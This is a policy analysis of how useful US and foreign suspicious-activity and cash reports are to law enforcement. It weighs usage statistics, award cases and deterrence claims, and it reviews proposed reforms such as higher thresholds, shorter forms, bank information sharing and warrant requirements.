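GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) points out that no statute or regulation defines "using" a report. Agencies count very different things, and the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026) shows that the figures vary widely even within one agency and year.

| Source and period | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2015–2018 | 72% | Federal staff on investigations who used any Bank Secrecy Act report for that work |
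| FinCEN, 2019, cited by GAO | At least 60% | SARs that law enforcement agencies had reviewed |
| FBI officials, cited by GAO | 100% | Bank Secrecy Act reports that the FBI searches electronically |
| IRS, fiscal 2025 | 94% | Criminal cases in which staff searched the filings |
| IRS, fiscal 2025 | 88.6% | New investigations whose main subject had at least one filing |
| IRS, fiscal 2025 | 11.7% | New investigations that began with a filing |
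| FBI, fiscal 2025, in FinCEN's review | 38.8% | Active complex financial crime investigations linked to a SAR or cash report |

FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* lists over 2.3 million searches through FinCEN's own tool, and the number rose to 2.52 million a year later. But one user may type a dozen variations of a name, so GAO's count of the separate cases for which law enforcement agencies searched the database is a better guide to how widely investigators rely on the reports. That count rose from 102,000 in 2014 to about 133,000 in 2018, though it leaves out agencies that download the data.

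The IRS's 88.6 percent counts any filing, so a restaurant owner under investigation for tax evasion would be included because of a report of one large cash deposit. Counting only SARs lowers the figure to 79.7 percent. The share also varies by crime. Over three years, 99 percent of refund fraud and similar cases had a filing on the main subject, but only 63 percent of employment tax cases did, so agents often pursued those cases without one.

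The IRS also reports a 98 percent conviction rate and an average sentence of 42 months for cases with filings. It gives no conviction rate for cases without filings, so readers cannot tell from this rate whether the filings made a difference. The same cases brought $799 million in seizures and $454 million in forfeitures. The IRS presents these sums as results for fiscal 2023 to 2025, but FinCEN describes them as averages.

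The FBI made 5,957 arrests in fiscal 2025 that FinCEN calls "tied to" Bank Secrecy Act reports, and 2,795 people with ties to the reports were convicted. The share of active investigations linked to a report ranged from 15.1 percent in international terrorism to 47.6 percent in organised drug crime. Even in complex financial crime, about six in ten investigations had no link. GAO warned in 2020 that the FBI's data could show a connection between a report and a suspect but not how the report affected the case.

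High use by investigators is compatible with low use of the average report, because there are far more reports than cases.

### Cases in which reports mattered

FinCEN's collection of cases shows more clearly what a report can add. One case began when New York police investigators, reviewing Bank Secrecy Act information, found signs that someone had sent cryptocurrency to a known terrorist group. They learned from further filings which financial companies the suspect's network used. They then obtained warrants for email and cloud accounts, where they found evidence that the suspect had played a major role in financing the group. A jury convicted the suspect on all counts, and the court sentenced the suspect to 18 years in prison. Some of the transactions involved only a few hundred dollars, so a bank or an analyst who looked only for large sums might have missed them.

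A case in western Washington began when investigators watching a drug trafficking organisation spotted a money courier. Their surveillance didn't show what the courier had done elsewhere. Suspicious activity reports revealed the courier's large, round-numbered deposits at many banks across the country, and similar reports led investigators to other people doing the same. The investigators set up daily searches for the pattern and asked the banks for supporting documents, which often included photographs of the depositors.

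Investigators reviewed more than 4,700 filings and obtained over 140 grand jury subpoenas. A grand jury indicted 18 people, nine of whom had pleaded guilty and been sentenced by the time FinCEN described the case. That is about one conviction for every 520 filings. But the daily flow of filings let the investigators follow the network, and they could not have known in advance which deposit would expose a new member. The success was partial, since they seized only $256,215 of the $17.4 million the organisation had moved.

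Court statistics also leave out money that investigators stop criminals from receiving. In a Utah biodiesel fraud, which the statistics count as five convictions, a company and its associates made more than $1 billion in false claims on the US government. FinCEN credits the reports with helping investigators identify the scheme and stop over $600 million in claims before the IRS paid them.

### Do the reports deter criminals?

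Reporting could also deter crime by making criminals afraid to use banks. This would work even if officials left most reports unread, as long as criminals believed that someone might read a report about them. The benefit would be very hard to observe, because deterred crimes produce no case files.

In FinCEN's annual user survey for fiscal 2025, 91 percent of respondents who searched the data found it valuable for "the detection and deterrence of illicit activity". The question does not separate deterrence from detection, and the investigators who answered it have no direct way of knowing which crimes people decided not to commit. Only about 1,400 users took part, and FinCEN warns that low response rates may make the results less useful.

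*Dirty Money*, a study that concluded lax reporting attracted criminals to some American banks, is more relevant because it implies that criminals care about being reported. But a launderer who moves to a laxer bank is still laundering money, so researchers would need evidence that crime fell overall to show deterrence.

The IRS's figures on cash reports suggest that any deterrent effect is limited. In two-thirds of the criminal investigations it opened in fiscal 2025, the main subject had at least one cash report, so these people had failed to stay below the $10,000 threshold or had not tried. In nearly nine in ten of those cases, a bank had added up several smaller transactions from the same day to reach the threshold. Some were probably clumsy attempts to avoid a report, and others ordinary activity such as a shop's morning and evening deposits. But the figures cover only people the IRS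 investigated, not those the rules deterred, so the size of the deterrent effect remains unknown.

### Chosen successes and missing records

Law enforcement agencies nominate their own cases for FinCEN's awards, and they have no reason to nominate cases in which reports wasted their time. The latest round drew 42 nominations from 39 agencies, with 96 convictions and $1.1 billion in seizures. At one of the ceremonies, FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, said the investigations and prosecutions "may not have been possible" without banks' reports.

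That may be true of the New York terrorism case, but it is harder to believe of another case in the collection. A business owner took over the daily running of the company and noticed that the payroll manager was receiving far more than the agreed hourly rate. The reports showed police large payroll deposits and cash withdrawals at more than four financial institutions, which presumably helped them find the money, but the owner had already identified the thief.

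An investigation can prompt the report that appears to support it. In the Law Commission's sample, for example, police had prompted some of the British consent requests. If American banks also file after police inquiries, some of the filings that the IRS and FBI match to their suspects will have resulted from the investigation rather than led to it.

GAO's survey is the defenders' best answer to both problems. GAO chose the respondents at random, so agencies could not pick out their successes. It also asked whether another source would have done as well, and although the answers are opinions, a count of matching names does not address that question.

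Critics also object that searches of the database don't show that the reports produced results, but defenders can reply that many police officers who might get results cannot search it themselves. In 2018 fewer than 1 percent of local police agencies had direct access, and 21 of the 50 largest local departments did not. The Arizona detective who looked up Joan Pike had access that most local agencies lack. Officers without it can ask a state coordinator to search for them, but they must supply a case number, so they cannot use the database to look for new cases. GAO estimated that 4 to 8 percent of state and local police departments asked for a search that year.

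Limited access may explain why useful reports go unread, but it also weakens the archive argument, because reports are of little use to officers who cannot look them up. FinCEN restricts access to control its oversight costs and protect confidential information about people who may be innocent. The same number of agencies had access in fiscal 2025 as in December 2018.

Congress tried to settle the matter with a 2021 law that required the Justice Department to report every year how often the filings led to further action and how much they contributed to arrests and convictions. The department's first report, in January 2022, contained none of the required statistics, only descriptions from 12 agencies and some figures that FinCEN already had.

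Officials gave GAO several reasons. Investigators may read more than 100 filings for one case and find only some of them useful. They mostly use the filings early on, to find bank records that later serve as evidence, and the department's systems do not record where each piece of evidence came from. Prosecutors usually leave SARs out of court documents because the law keeps them confidential. Reviewing thousands of documents at the end of a case would take staff away from other investigations.

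These are good reasons why court records understate the value of the reports, but they do not justify the lack of any internal count. The Secret Service recorded 313 investigations in 2020 and 275 in 2021 that used the reports, and the IRS already tracked cases that began with a report. The Justice Department left out both agencies' data because it had no procedure for following up its requests. The FBI's newer totals of arrests and convictions partly provide what Congress wanted, though they link the reports to these outcomes without showing that the reports led to them.

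One of the missing statistics, the time between a report's filing and its use, would test the archive argument directly. Congress requested this figure, but neither the IRS nor the Secret Service tracked it when GAO asked. If investigators often rely on reports that are three or five years old, a report that nobody has read after a year may still prove valuable. If they nearly always use reports from the past few months, most older reports will probably never be used.

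## The case for changing what banks must report

Even if the report on Joan Pike helped the detective in Arizona, her bank may not have needed to spend hours writing it, and the law may not need to make banks write millions of others like it. A third group accepts that reports help the police but thinks the law requires the wrong ones. It includes bank lobbyists, members of Congress, former officials and privacy campaigners, whose proposals differ and partly conflict. Some would raise the minimum amounts that trigger a report, or let banks send short reports in routine cases. Others would tell banks which crimes matter most and which reports proved useful, or let banks share information with each other before they report anyone. Privacy campaigners would mostly replace the reports with warrants.

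Governments have made the smaller changes and are still debating most of the larger ones.

| Change | Where | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National crime priorities and more feedback to banks | US | Law since January 2021, only partly carried out |
| Guidance that trims the paperwork around SARs | US | Issued October 2025, leaves legal duties as they were |
| New rule for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes | US | Proposed April 2026 |
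| Higher reporting thresholds | US | Bills in both houses of Congress, not law |
| Legal protection for firms that share customer information | UK | In force since January 2024 |
| No consent request needed to pay out sums under £3,000 when closing an account | UK | In force since July 2025 |
| Single rulebook, with a common report format | EU | Adopted 2024, applies from July 2027 |

### Raising the thresholds

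The simplest proposal is to stop requiring reports on smaller sums. A House bill, the *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026), would raise the usual SAR threshold from $5,000 to $10,000, the one for money services businesses from $2,000 to $3,000, and the one for cash reports from $10,000 to $30,000. It would also adjust all three for inflation every five years. A Senate bill, the STREAMLINE Act, contains the same figures, according to *Kennedy, Tim Scott introduce bill to cut red tape* (2025), a release from Senator Kennedy's office.

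Regulators set the $5,000 threshold in the 1990s. Prices have roughly doubled since then, so the new figure would do little more than restore the threshold's original value. Inflation has eroded the cash threshold far more. Anthony (2026), a researcher at the libertarian Cato Institute, traces it to an executive order of 1945, when $10,000 was worth about $180,000 in today's money. FinCEN raises its penalties with inflation but not the thresholds, so each year the rules cover payments worth less in real terms, without anyone voting for the change.

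In a June letter to FinCEN, French Hill and Warren Davidson, two chairmen at the House Financial Services Committee (2026), blamed the old thresholds for "tens of millions of unused reports". They cited a GAO finding that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4 percent of cash reports, and a Bank Policy Institute finding that 4 percent of SARs led to follow-up. The GAO figure is good evidence for a higher cash threshold but doesn't cover SARs. The Bank Policy Institute figure dates from 2018, but the chairmen cited it alongside the number of reports filed in 2025.

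The bill's sponsor expects it to cut banks' compliance burden by 60 to 80 percent, according to *Rep. Loudermilk on Committee Advancing Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026), but the statement gives no calculation. A cut that large would have to come mostly from cash reports, because a bank can tell from the amount alone that it no longer needs to file one. Most of the work on a SAR is deciding whether the activity is suspicious.

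Joan Pike forwarded $8,300, so the bill would no longer require her bank to report her, though it still could. A bank that wanted to save money would not, but one that files out of fear of its regulator probably would, so the higher threshold might have the least effect on the banks that file most defensively. The amount is also a poor guide to a report's value, as the New York terrorism case showed.

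Supporters of the bill can reasonably reply that banks must add related transactions together, so Pike would probably have passed $10,000 if she had carried on for another week. The higher threshold would mostly miss people who stop early or spread their payments across several banks.

The House committee approved the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. In July, Loudermilk and a Democratic colleague, Darren Soto, tried to attach the new thresholds to the annual defence bill with support from the credit union lobby, according to America's Credit Unions in *Supporting CTR/SAR modernizations, MBL relief in House NDAA*. The House then passed a defence bill with no financial provisions, the same group reported in *House clears FY27 NDAA, government funding through Dec. 4*. The Treasury may act without Congress. FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, told lawmakers in July that the thresholds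 "are being discussed at the highest levels of Treasury leadership", as Roland (2026) reported in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 already required the Treasury to review the thresholds, and the House bill would order it to finish that review and two others from the same Act.

Britain has no minimum sum for an ordinary report, but it has relaxed the rules on consent requests. A bank that ends its relationship with a suspect customer may now return a balance of less than £3,000 without asking the UKFIU for a defence. The limit was £1,000 until July 2025. A second exception lets a bank hold back an amount equal to the suspected funds and release the rest. This exception might have helped David Lonsdale, the barrister whose bank left him with £20 at Christmas.

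Under these exceptions, banks do not have to request a defence, but they must still report the suspicion. The police therefore still get the information and lose only the chance to stop a small payment. This makes the British change less risky than the American proposal, although it also saves banks less work. The customer whose expired entry stamp led to a forfeiture had just over £10,000 in the account, so the bank would still have to ask for a defence today.

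### Less paperwork for routine cases

A bank can also save time by writing less about each customer. FinCEN (2025) and four other regulators issued guidance in October 2025 that answers four questions about SARs:

- A bank need not report cash transactions just because they fall near the $10,000 threshold. It must have some reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid a cash report.
- After it files a report, a bank need not carry out a separate review of the customer to see whether the activity has continued. Its ordinary monitoring can do that job.
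- A bank need not follow FinCEN's suggested timetable for repeat reports. If it does, the second report comes about 150 days after it first noticed the activity.
- A bank need not record why it decided not to file. If it chooses to, a short note will usually do.

None of this changes the law, but it shows how much of the work had developed through custom. In 2000, FinCEN suggested as a "general rule of thumb" that banks report continuing activity at least every 90 days. Over the next 25 years, banks and examiners came to treat the suggestion as a duty to review the customer again after each report. The guidance about cash could matter even more, because according to Anthony, the two most common reasons for filing a SAR are that transactions fall below the cash-report threshold and that the bank doesn't know where the customer's money came from.

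When FinCEN (2025) announced the guidance, John Hurley, the Treasury official responsible for financial intelligence, said that reports should help police without "overwhelming the system with noise". Whether banks file less will depend largely on their examiners. A compliance officer who has spent ten years carefully documenting every closed case will want to see an inspection or two go well before stopping. Hill and Davidson want FinCEN to write the guidance's answers into a binding rule, which would better protect the officer.

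The reports could also be shorter. The American Bankers Association complains that the forms are full of boxes that police don't read. ABA Banking Journal reported that Michael Faulkender, then Deputy Treasury Secretary, told bankers in June 2025 that the Treasury was looking at ways to streamline SARs, including the form. The House bill would give the Treasury 360 days to review its forms, including how far banks could automate them.

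A short form could work well for reporting structuring (splitting up cash transactions to avoid a report), because the dates, branches and amounts show the pattern and a paragraph of prose adds little. In 2019 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, considered one bank's plan to produce structuring reports automatically. The October guidance leaves the agency's letter on the subject in effect.

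Carole House, a former White House and FinCEN official, goes further in *Testimony of Carole House* (2026), prepared for a May hearing in the House of Representatives. The testimony proposes standard data formats, like those companies use to warn each other of cyberattacks, with separate attachments for different types of crime. A computer could then match a wallet address in one bank's report with the same address in another's without anyone having to search the text for it.

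The detective in Pike's case needed her name, her bank and the wallet address, all of which a short report could hold. It would leave out the written explanation, the only part that would record that a man she met online had asked her to pass on the money. That fact might persuade the detective to treat her as a witness. The bank would still have its notes, which police can request, so the loss is tolerable if they do. A short form might also lead banks to send more reports, which Takáts warned could result from anything that makes reporting cheaper.

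### Telling banks which crimes matter

Congress tried to shift banks' attention through the Anti-Money Laundering Act, which it passed in January 2021 as part of a defence bill. The Act requires the Treasury to publish national priorities and regulators to examine how well banks have built those priorities into their work. FinCEN published the first list of eight that June: corruption, cybercrime, terrorist financing, fraud, transnational criminal organisations, drug trafficking, human trafficking and smuggling, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction.

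Banks don't yet have to act on the list, because FinCEN has not finished the rule that would require it. It proposed one in July 2024 and replaced it with a new proposal in April 2026. The new proposal (FinCEN, 2026) would let banks move staff and money from lower-risk customers to higher-risk ones. Once a bank had set up a proper programme, its regulator could take certain kinds of action only over the most serious failures in running it, and would have to consult FinCEN first.

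In the proposal, FinCEN also accepts that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that a bank could earn credit for trying new methods, including AI tools, if it could show results. The Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule in July, under which it would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures. Morrison Foerster still described both as proposals in late October. FinCEN has suggested that its rule take effect 12 months after the final version is published, so it would start in late 2027 at the earliest.

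This proposal addresses defensive filing more directly than a higher threshold does, because it lowers the risk to a bank of closing a weak case. But it leaves the reporting duty unchanged. A bank could assign fewer people to its quiet retail customers but would still have to file if one of them looked suspicious. The consultancy K2 Integrity lists other omissions, including the rules for SARs and cash reports, better information from police about how they use the reports, and information sharing between banks. Hill and Davidson wrote that they were "deeply disappointed" that the proposal did not address thresholds.

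Critics worry that setting priorities will lead banks to stop looking for anything that isn't on the list, but the 2021 list is so broad that this would rarely matter for serious crime. A loan shark who collects through a payment app might fit none of the eight entries, but most large criminal businesses fit several. The list's breadth also limits its benefit, because a bank that must give priority to fraud, drugs, corruption and cybercrime still has little guidance on what it can neglect.

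A harder problem is that any sensible risk assessment would put Joan Pike among the customers who need the least attention, because she has a steady wage, a small balance and eleven years with the same bank. Yet she is moving the proceeds of fraud, which is a national priority. Criminals recruit people like her because they look harmless. The reformers can answer that the bank's software would still check her account and that the duty to report would still apply. They also accept that banks will miss some cases, and think this is worth it for better work on the others.

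Carole House supports cutting needless work but argues that a reform which reduces what the authorities can see, without improving anything else, is not modernisation. Banks have already lost one source of help they expected, a register of the real owners of American companies. Congress had planned the register, which would have let banks check who was behind a customer, but in August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted domestic companies from reporting their owners.

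Priorities also have to be updated. The law requires this at least every four years, so the first update was due by mid-2025, but the background to the April proposal by FinCEN (2026) still refers to the 2021 list. Banks are also wary. When FinCEN first asked for views on the idea in 2020, many of the 111 comments welcomed the aim, but there was widespread concern about the work of rebuilding programmes around a government list.

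### Telling banks which reports helped

A bank that files 36,000 reports a year seldom learns what happened to them. It can't tell whether its reports on money mules are more useful than its reports on cash deposits, so it has little basis for changing how many of each it files. Congress wanted the 2020 Act to give banks "more routine and systemic" feedback from police and regulators.

So far, American banks mainly receive feedback about crime in general. In September 2026, FinCEN published an analysis of 33,904 filings on investment scams involving digital assets, covering about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity, according to Morrison Foerster. A bank can use such an analysis to improve its monitoring rules, but the analysis doesn't show which of the bank's own reports a detective opened.

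The European Union will require more regular feedback. Under a directive that member states must write into national law by July 2027, each FIU must give firms feedback at least once a year, individually or by sector. The feedback must cover the quality and timeliness of the reports and how well firms describe their suspicions. However, an FIU can judge a report complete and punctual without knowing whether it was ever useful. The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), which began work in Frankfurt in July 2025, must draft a common format for the reports, which should make it easier to compare reports from different countries. From 2028, AMLA will also directly supervise about 40 of the riskiest financial firms.

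Britain has put most of its effort into how reports are filed and processed. Its reform programme, which began under a 2019 plan against economic crime, paid for the new filing portal and search system and for more staff at the UKFIU, but the legal meaning of suspicion stayed the same.

Feedback about individual reports can mislead a bank. Suppose FinCEN had told Pike's bank after a year that nobody had used its report on her. The bank might have concluded that such reports were useless, but the detective searched for her name two months later. Feedback can also reveal a secret investigation, because telling a bank that police valued its report shows that they are interested in the customer. Publishing figures for each type of report, after a delay of several years, would avoid both problems. But someone would have to record how police used the reports, and the Justice Department has not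 managed to do that even when Congress ordered it to.

### Letting banks compare notes

Other reformers think the main problem is that a bank knows too little when it writes a report. Pike's bank can see that nine strangers sent her money, but only the strangers' banks can see that three of them have since complained of fraud. If the banks shared information before reporting, they could send one good report instead of several weak ones, or perhaps none if the money really was for furniture.

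Section 314(b) of the PATRIOT Act already lets American banks share information with each other, but few SARs mention it. One reason may be that banks are unsure what the law protects, since the section mentions money laundering and terrorism but not fraud. In June 2026, FinCEN explained what banks may share to stop scams, as Pape (2026) reported in *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*. The Bank Policy Institute welcomed the guidance but wants Congress to put the protection into law, because an agency can withdraw its guidance. Carole House wants the statute to name fraud, cybercrime and sanctions violations, and to protect other companies as well as financial institutions. She also wants FinCEN to finish the pilot scheme for sharing SARs themselves that Congress created in the 2020 Act.

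Britain's Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce (JMLIT), which began in 2015, is the best-known standing partnership in which banks and police share information on named suspects or types of crime. Police give the names of suspects to a group of large banks, which search their records. By the early 2020s, the National Crime Agency credited the taskforce with supporting more than 950 investigations, which had contributed to over 280 arrests and the seizure or restraint of more than £86 million. The banks had also identified over 7,400 suspect accounts.

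That works out at about eight accounts and £90,000 for each investigation, and fewer than one arrest for every three investigations. These are respectable results for a small group, but they were reported by the agency that runs it, and nobody knows how many of the arrests police would have made anyway. The taskforce also starts with people police already suspect, which explains much of its success, so the results don't show that such partnerships could replace reports on unknown people. JMLIT could have helped the detective in Arizona after the widower complained, but nobody would have given it Pike's name before then.

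Singapore's system lets banks start the exchange. In April 2024, the country's central bank opened COSMIC, a platform on which six large banks can share information about customers who show several warning signs of misusing companies, misusing trade finance, or financing weapons of mass destruction. A bank can ask another bank about a customer, send it information unprompted, or post an alert that the other participants can see. COSMIC is aimed at companies that move money through several banks, so it wouldn't cover a retail customer like Pike.

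Sharing can also spread a mistake. Suppose Pike really had sold her furniture, and her bank warned five others that she might be a mule. She could lose her account and be unable to open another, and because of the secrecy rules, she might never learn why. Each bank might also treat the others' caution as new evidence, when all of it came from a single alert.

These systems have safeguards against spreading one bank's mistake to others. Singapore requires banks to make their own assessment of a customer and bars them from ending the relationship based on COSMIC information alone. The EU regulation will allow partnerships on similar terms from July 2027, and supervisors must check each one before it starts. In Britain, data protection law still applies when firms share information to fight economic crime, although the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 protects them from claims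 for breach of confidence. Reformers can also argue that sharing corrects mistakes, because another bank may hold the invoice that explains a strange payment. Sharing could plausibly do both, and the count of arrests from JMLIT isn't enough to tell which effect is larger, because it leaves out customers who wrongly lost their accounts.

### Requiring a warrant

Privacy campaigners think better reports would not solve the problem. Nicholas Anthony argues that the government should not receive a person's private financial records unless a judge has found reason to investigate that person. Testifying to Congress in May 2026, Anthony cited a Cato Institute survey in which 83 percent of Americans said the government should need a warrant to see their financial records. The Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act in 1974, but two justices in the majority warned that a significant extension of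 the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions. Anthony thinks inflation alone has since extended the rules that far.

Recent orders along the Mexican border illustrate this argument. In 2025, FinCEN lowered the threshold for cash reports there from $10,000 to $200 for money services businesses. One small firm expected to go from nine reports a week to 50,000. A court in Texas suspended the order as unreasonable, comparing it to using "a blunderbuss to target a fly". FinCEN then issued a new order with a $1,000 threshold, covering an area with 3.2 million people. When members of Congress asked how many criminals the orders had helped catch, FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, could not tell them.

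Anthony also argues that the public gets very little in exchange for its privacy. American firms spend an estimated $59 billion a year on compliance and filed 28.7 million reports, yet these prompted only 275 investigations by the IRS. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because three-quarters of the reports were cash reports, and nobody expects a single cash report to start an investigation. The 275 investigations also come from only one agency, and they exclude the far larger number of cases that began some other way but in which its agents used reports, as Legis1 pointed out before the hearing. The $59 billion estimate comes from a study for LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products, and it covers the whole cost of fighting financial crime.

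The privacy objection doesn't depend on these numbers, because someone who believes the state needs a reason before it looks at a bank account will believe so even if the search turns out to be useful. Carole House defines privacy as control over who may see the records and under what conditions. On that view, the remedy is to limit access, as Britain does by letting only trained and accredited officers search its database. This would not satisfy Anthony, who thinks the harm occurs when the bank sends the report.

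The Bank Privacy Reform Act, a bill by Representative John Rose that Anthony discusses in *Questions for the Record* (2026), would put much of Anthony's position into law. Banks would still keep records, but they would no longer routinely report their customers, and agencies would normally need a warrant to see an account.

The effect on police would depend on how a case begins. The widower's own bank statement shows that he sent money to Joan Pike, so once he complained, the detective would have had good grounds to ask a judge for her records. The inquiry would have taken longer but probably reached the same wallet address. But in the New York terrorism case, investigators found the first signs of the crime in the filings, and without those filings they would have had nothing to show a judge.

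## What share of reports leads to action

The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia all count the suspicious activity reports they receive. But when GAO compared the four in 2022, none published comprehensive statistics on legal outcomes, so nobody can say what share of reports ends in a conviction. Partial figures range from a fraction of 1 percent to about 10 percent, largely because they measure different things, such as a detective's call to the bank, a new investigation or a frozen account.

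### How many reports there are

American firms filed 4.3 million reports in fiscal 2022, and the number rose every year to 4.8 million in fiscal 2025. British filings have stopped growing. The UKFIU received 573,085 reports in 2019–20 and 901,255 in 2021–22, a record at the time, according to WiredGov's *Suspicious Activity Report (SARs) Annual Report 2022* (2023). The total had fallen to 872,048 by 2023–24, according to the accountants' magazine AAT Comment, and the National Crime Agency counted 866,616 in 2024–25.

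National FIUs in the European Union received about a million reports in 2014, when Britain was still a member, according to a count published in 2017 by Europol, the EU's police agency. *65% van meldingen aan Financial Intelligence Units*, from the Dutch criminal-law site Bijzonder Strafrecht, gives Britain's share as 36 percent and the Netherlands' as 31 percent. The other 26 members, including Germany, therefore filed about a third of the reports.

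| Place and year | What the total counts | Total | Next step on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, fiscal 2025 | Suspicious activity reports | 4.8 million | Up to 20,132 named people whom five FBI programmes were investigating |
| UK, year to March 2025 | Suspicious activity reports, including consent requests | 866,616 | Authorities denied suspects £382.6 million |
| UK, year to March 2024 | As above | 872,048 | 1,785 orders to freeze, restrain or forfeit assets after refused consent requests |
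| EU, 2014 | All reports to national FIUs | About 1 million | Authorities investigated about 10% further |
| Netherlands, 2014 | Mostly "unusual" transactions | About 310,000 | FIU-Nederland declared some suspicious and passed them on |
| Germany and 25 other EU members, 2014 | Reports under each country's own rules | About 330,000 together | Included in the EU's 10% |
| Canada, 2019–20 | Suspicious transaction reports | 386,102 | No comprehensive outcome statistics |
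| Australia, 2019–20 | Suspicious matter reports | 265,000 | No comprehensive outcome statistics |

Published totals differ even for the United States. *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, also uses FinCEN data but gives a total of 4.1 million for calendar 2025. It reports growth of 8 percent, which implies about 3.8 million reports in 2024, while FinCEN's total for fiscal 2024 was 4.7 million. Different starting months can't alone explain such a large gap in two successive years, so the two totals probably include different kinds of filing.

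The estimate of longer-term growth depends on which count is used. GAO took its figure of 2.4 million reports for fiscal 2020 from FinCEN's public statistics. Reports have since doubled in five years if the later count is 4.8 million, or grown by about 70 percent if it is 4.1 million.

A few firms can also move the national total. Ten filers sent about 45 percent of American reports in fiscal 2024, according to FinCEN, an average of more than 200,000 each. If one of them stopped reporting some routine pattern, the total could drop by tens of thousands without any change in crime.

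### Where the 4 percent comes from

The two House chairmen's letter to FinCEN cited a figure of 4 percent for the share of reports that lead to follow-up. That figure covers reports from 2017 and comes from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 Bank Policy Institute survey of 19 of the lobby group's member banks, with assets from about $50 billion to more than $500 billion. In 2017 the banks reviewed around 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 SARs, or about one for every 25 alerts. Some of the banks kept records of inquiries from law enforcement, and at the median bank in that group, 4 percent of SARs drew a follow-up inquiry.

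A median gives equal weight to a bank that files 300,000 reports and one that files 10,000. Suppose three banks filed 300,000, 20,000 and 10,000 reports, and police followed up on 1, 4 and 9 percent of them, respectively. The median would be 4 percent, but police would have followed up on only 1.4 percent of all reports. If the largest and smallest banks swapped rates, the median would still be 4 percent, but the overall share would be 8.5 percent. The Bank Policy Institute's median is therefore not the share of all 640,000 reports that drew an inquiry, although people often quote it that way. When the institute repeated the number in 2024, it left out that only some banks had recorded inquiries.

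A bank also sees only part of what police do. Joan Pike's bank would have recorded a follow-up only after fourteen months, too late for a survey at the end of the first year. If the Arizona detective had read the report and gone straight to the cryptocurrency exchange, the bank would never have known. When police do contact a bank, the inquiry is evidence of their interest but not of a result, because they may learn nothing from the documents they request or may already have been investigating the person.

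The same survey allows a rough check of the 4 percent figure. The banks rated about 2.36 million customers as high-risk. At the median bank, around 6 percent of these customers were the subject of a SAR, and 0.3 percent drew an inquiry from law enforcement. If both percentages refer to all the high-risk customers, law enforcement asked about roughly one customer for every 20 the banks reported, or 5 percent. The 4 percent figure is therefore plausible for inquiries to large banks in 2017, but we can infer little from it about how many reports law enforcement reads.

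The 19 banks in the survey spent about $2.4 billion on compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act. If police did follow up 4 percent of the banks' 640,000 reports, the banks spent about $94,000 for each report that drew an inquiry. That figure is too high, because the same money paid for identity checks and 5.2 million cash reports, but even a tenth of it would be a lot for an inquiry that might be only a phone call and lead nowhere.

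The institute has not updated the figure. In its May testimony to Congress, *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century*, Court (2026) argued that most filings have limited value for law enforcement but gave no newer percentage. The institute campaigns for fewer reports and could ask its members for a new count. Nearly all the growth in filings since 2020 came after the survey, and the share that leads to action could have risen or fallen.

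### Europol's 10 percent

Europol's 2017 study, *From Suspicion to Action*, found that authorities in the EU investigated only about 10 percent of reports further. The American figure is less than half that, but the two measure different events. The American survey counted only inquiries that reached the banks, while a European bank may hear nothing when its FIU passes a report to police.

The European average also combines very different systems. Britain and the Netherlands supplied about two-thirds of the reports, and the Dutch ones included transactions that were merely unusual. As a hypothetical example, if authorities looked further into 5 percent of British and Dutch reports and 20 percent of everyone else's, the average would be about 10 percent, which describes neither group. A low EU-wide share could therefore reflect the Dutch decision to collect more reports and filter them later.

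The trend in Europol's figure is more informative than its level. Europol reported that the share had barely changed since 2006, while the number of reports kept rising. Authorities must therefore have looked further into more reports each year, roughly in step with the total. If nearly all the additional reports had been worthless, the share would probably have fallen. This is some evidence against the crying-wolf theory, but it isn't strong, because an FIU could keep the share steady by setting aside the same proportion of its caseload every year.

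### Britain's consent requests

Britain publishes the outcomes of consent requests. A refusal can lead directly to an order against an account, so there are far fewer steps than usual between the report and the result.

The UKFIU received 57,666 requests in 2024–25, up 1 percent from the year before, according to the Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026). They made up about one in 15 British reports. In the previous year, 1,785 orders to freeze, restrain or forfeit assets followed refusals, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2025). That is about three orders for every 100 requests, or two for every 1,000 reports of any kind.

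Neither ratio is exactly the share of reports that lead to action. One request can lead to orders against several accounts, as happened to the bank customer with the expired entry stamp. Several requests can also concern one account, and if a court first freezes money and later forfeits it, the same money may count twice. A freezing order does not establish that the customer committed a crime. The second ratio is also accurate only if the other 14 in 15 reports achieved nothing, and Britain doesn't publish comparable figures for them.

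The sums of money are even harder to interpret. British authorities denied suspects £138.6 million in 2020–21 and £305.7 million in 2021–22. Clifford Chance reports that the value fell from £232.2 million to £183.5 million in 2023–24, even though the number of orders rose by 9 percent. The next year it more than doubled, to a record £382.6 million, while the number of reports fell by 0.6 percent. The quality of banks' reports is very unlikely to have doubled in a year. A few large accounts could produce swings like these, so the sums are a poor measure of the average report's quality.

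### Why both sides' numbers can be true

Defenders of the system point out that most investigations of certain kinds use reports. Critics answer that investigators use hardly any of the reports filed. Both claims can be true at once, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose police agencies run 4,000 investigations in a year, and 85 percent of them, or 3,400, use suspicious activity reports. If each of those uses ten reports, and no two use the same one, they use 34,000 in total. American firms filed 4.6 million reports in fiscal 2023. If firms file that many in our example, investigators use about 0.7 percent of them.

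Small changes in the definition of "use" produce quite different answers from the same investigations.

| Question | Illustrative calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What share of investigations use reports? | 3,400 of 4,000 | 85% |
| What share of reports do investigators read, if they read 100 for each case? | 340,000 of 4.6 million | 7.4% |
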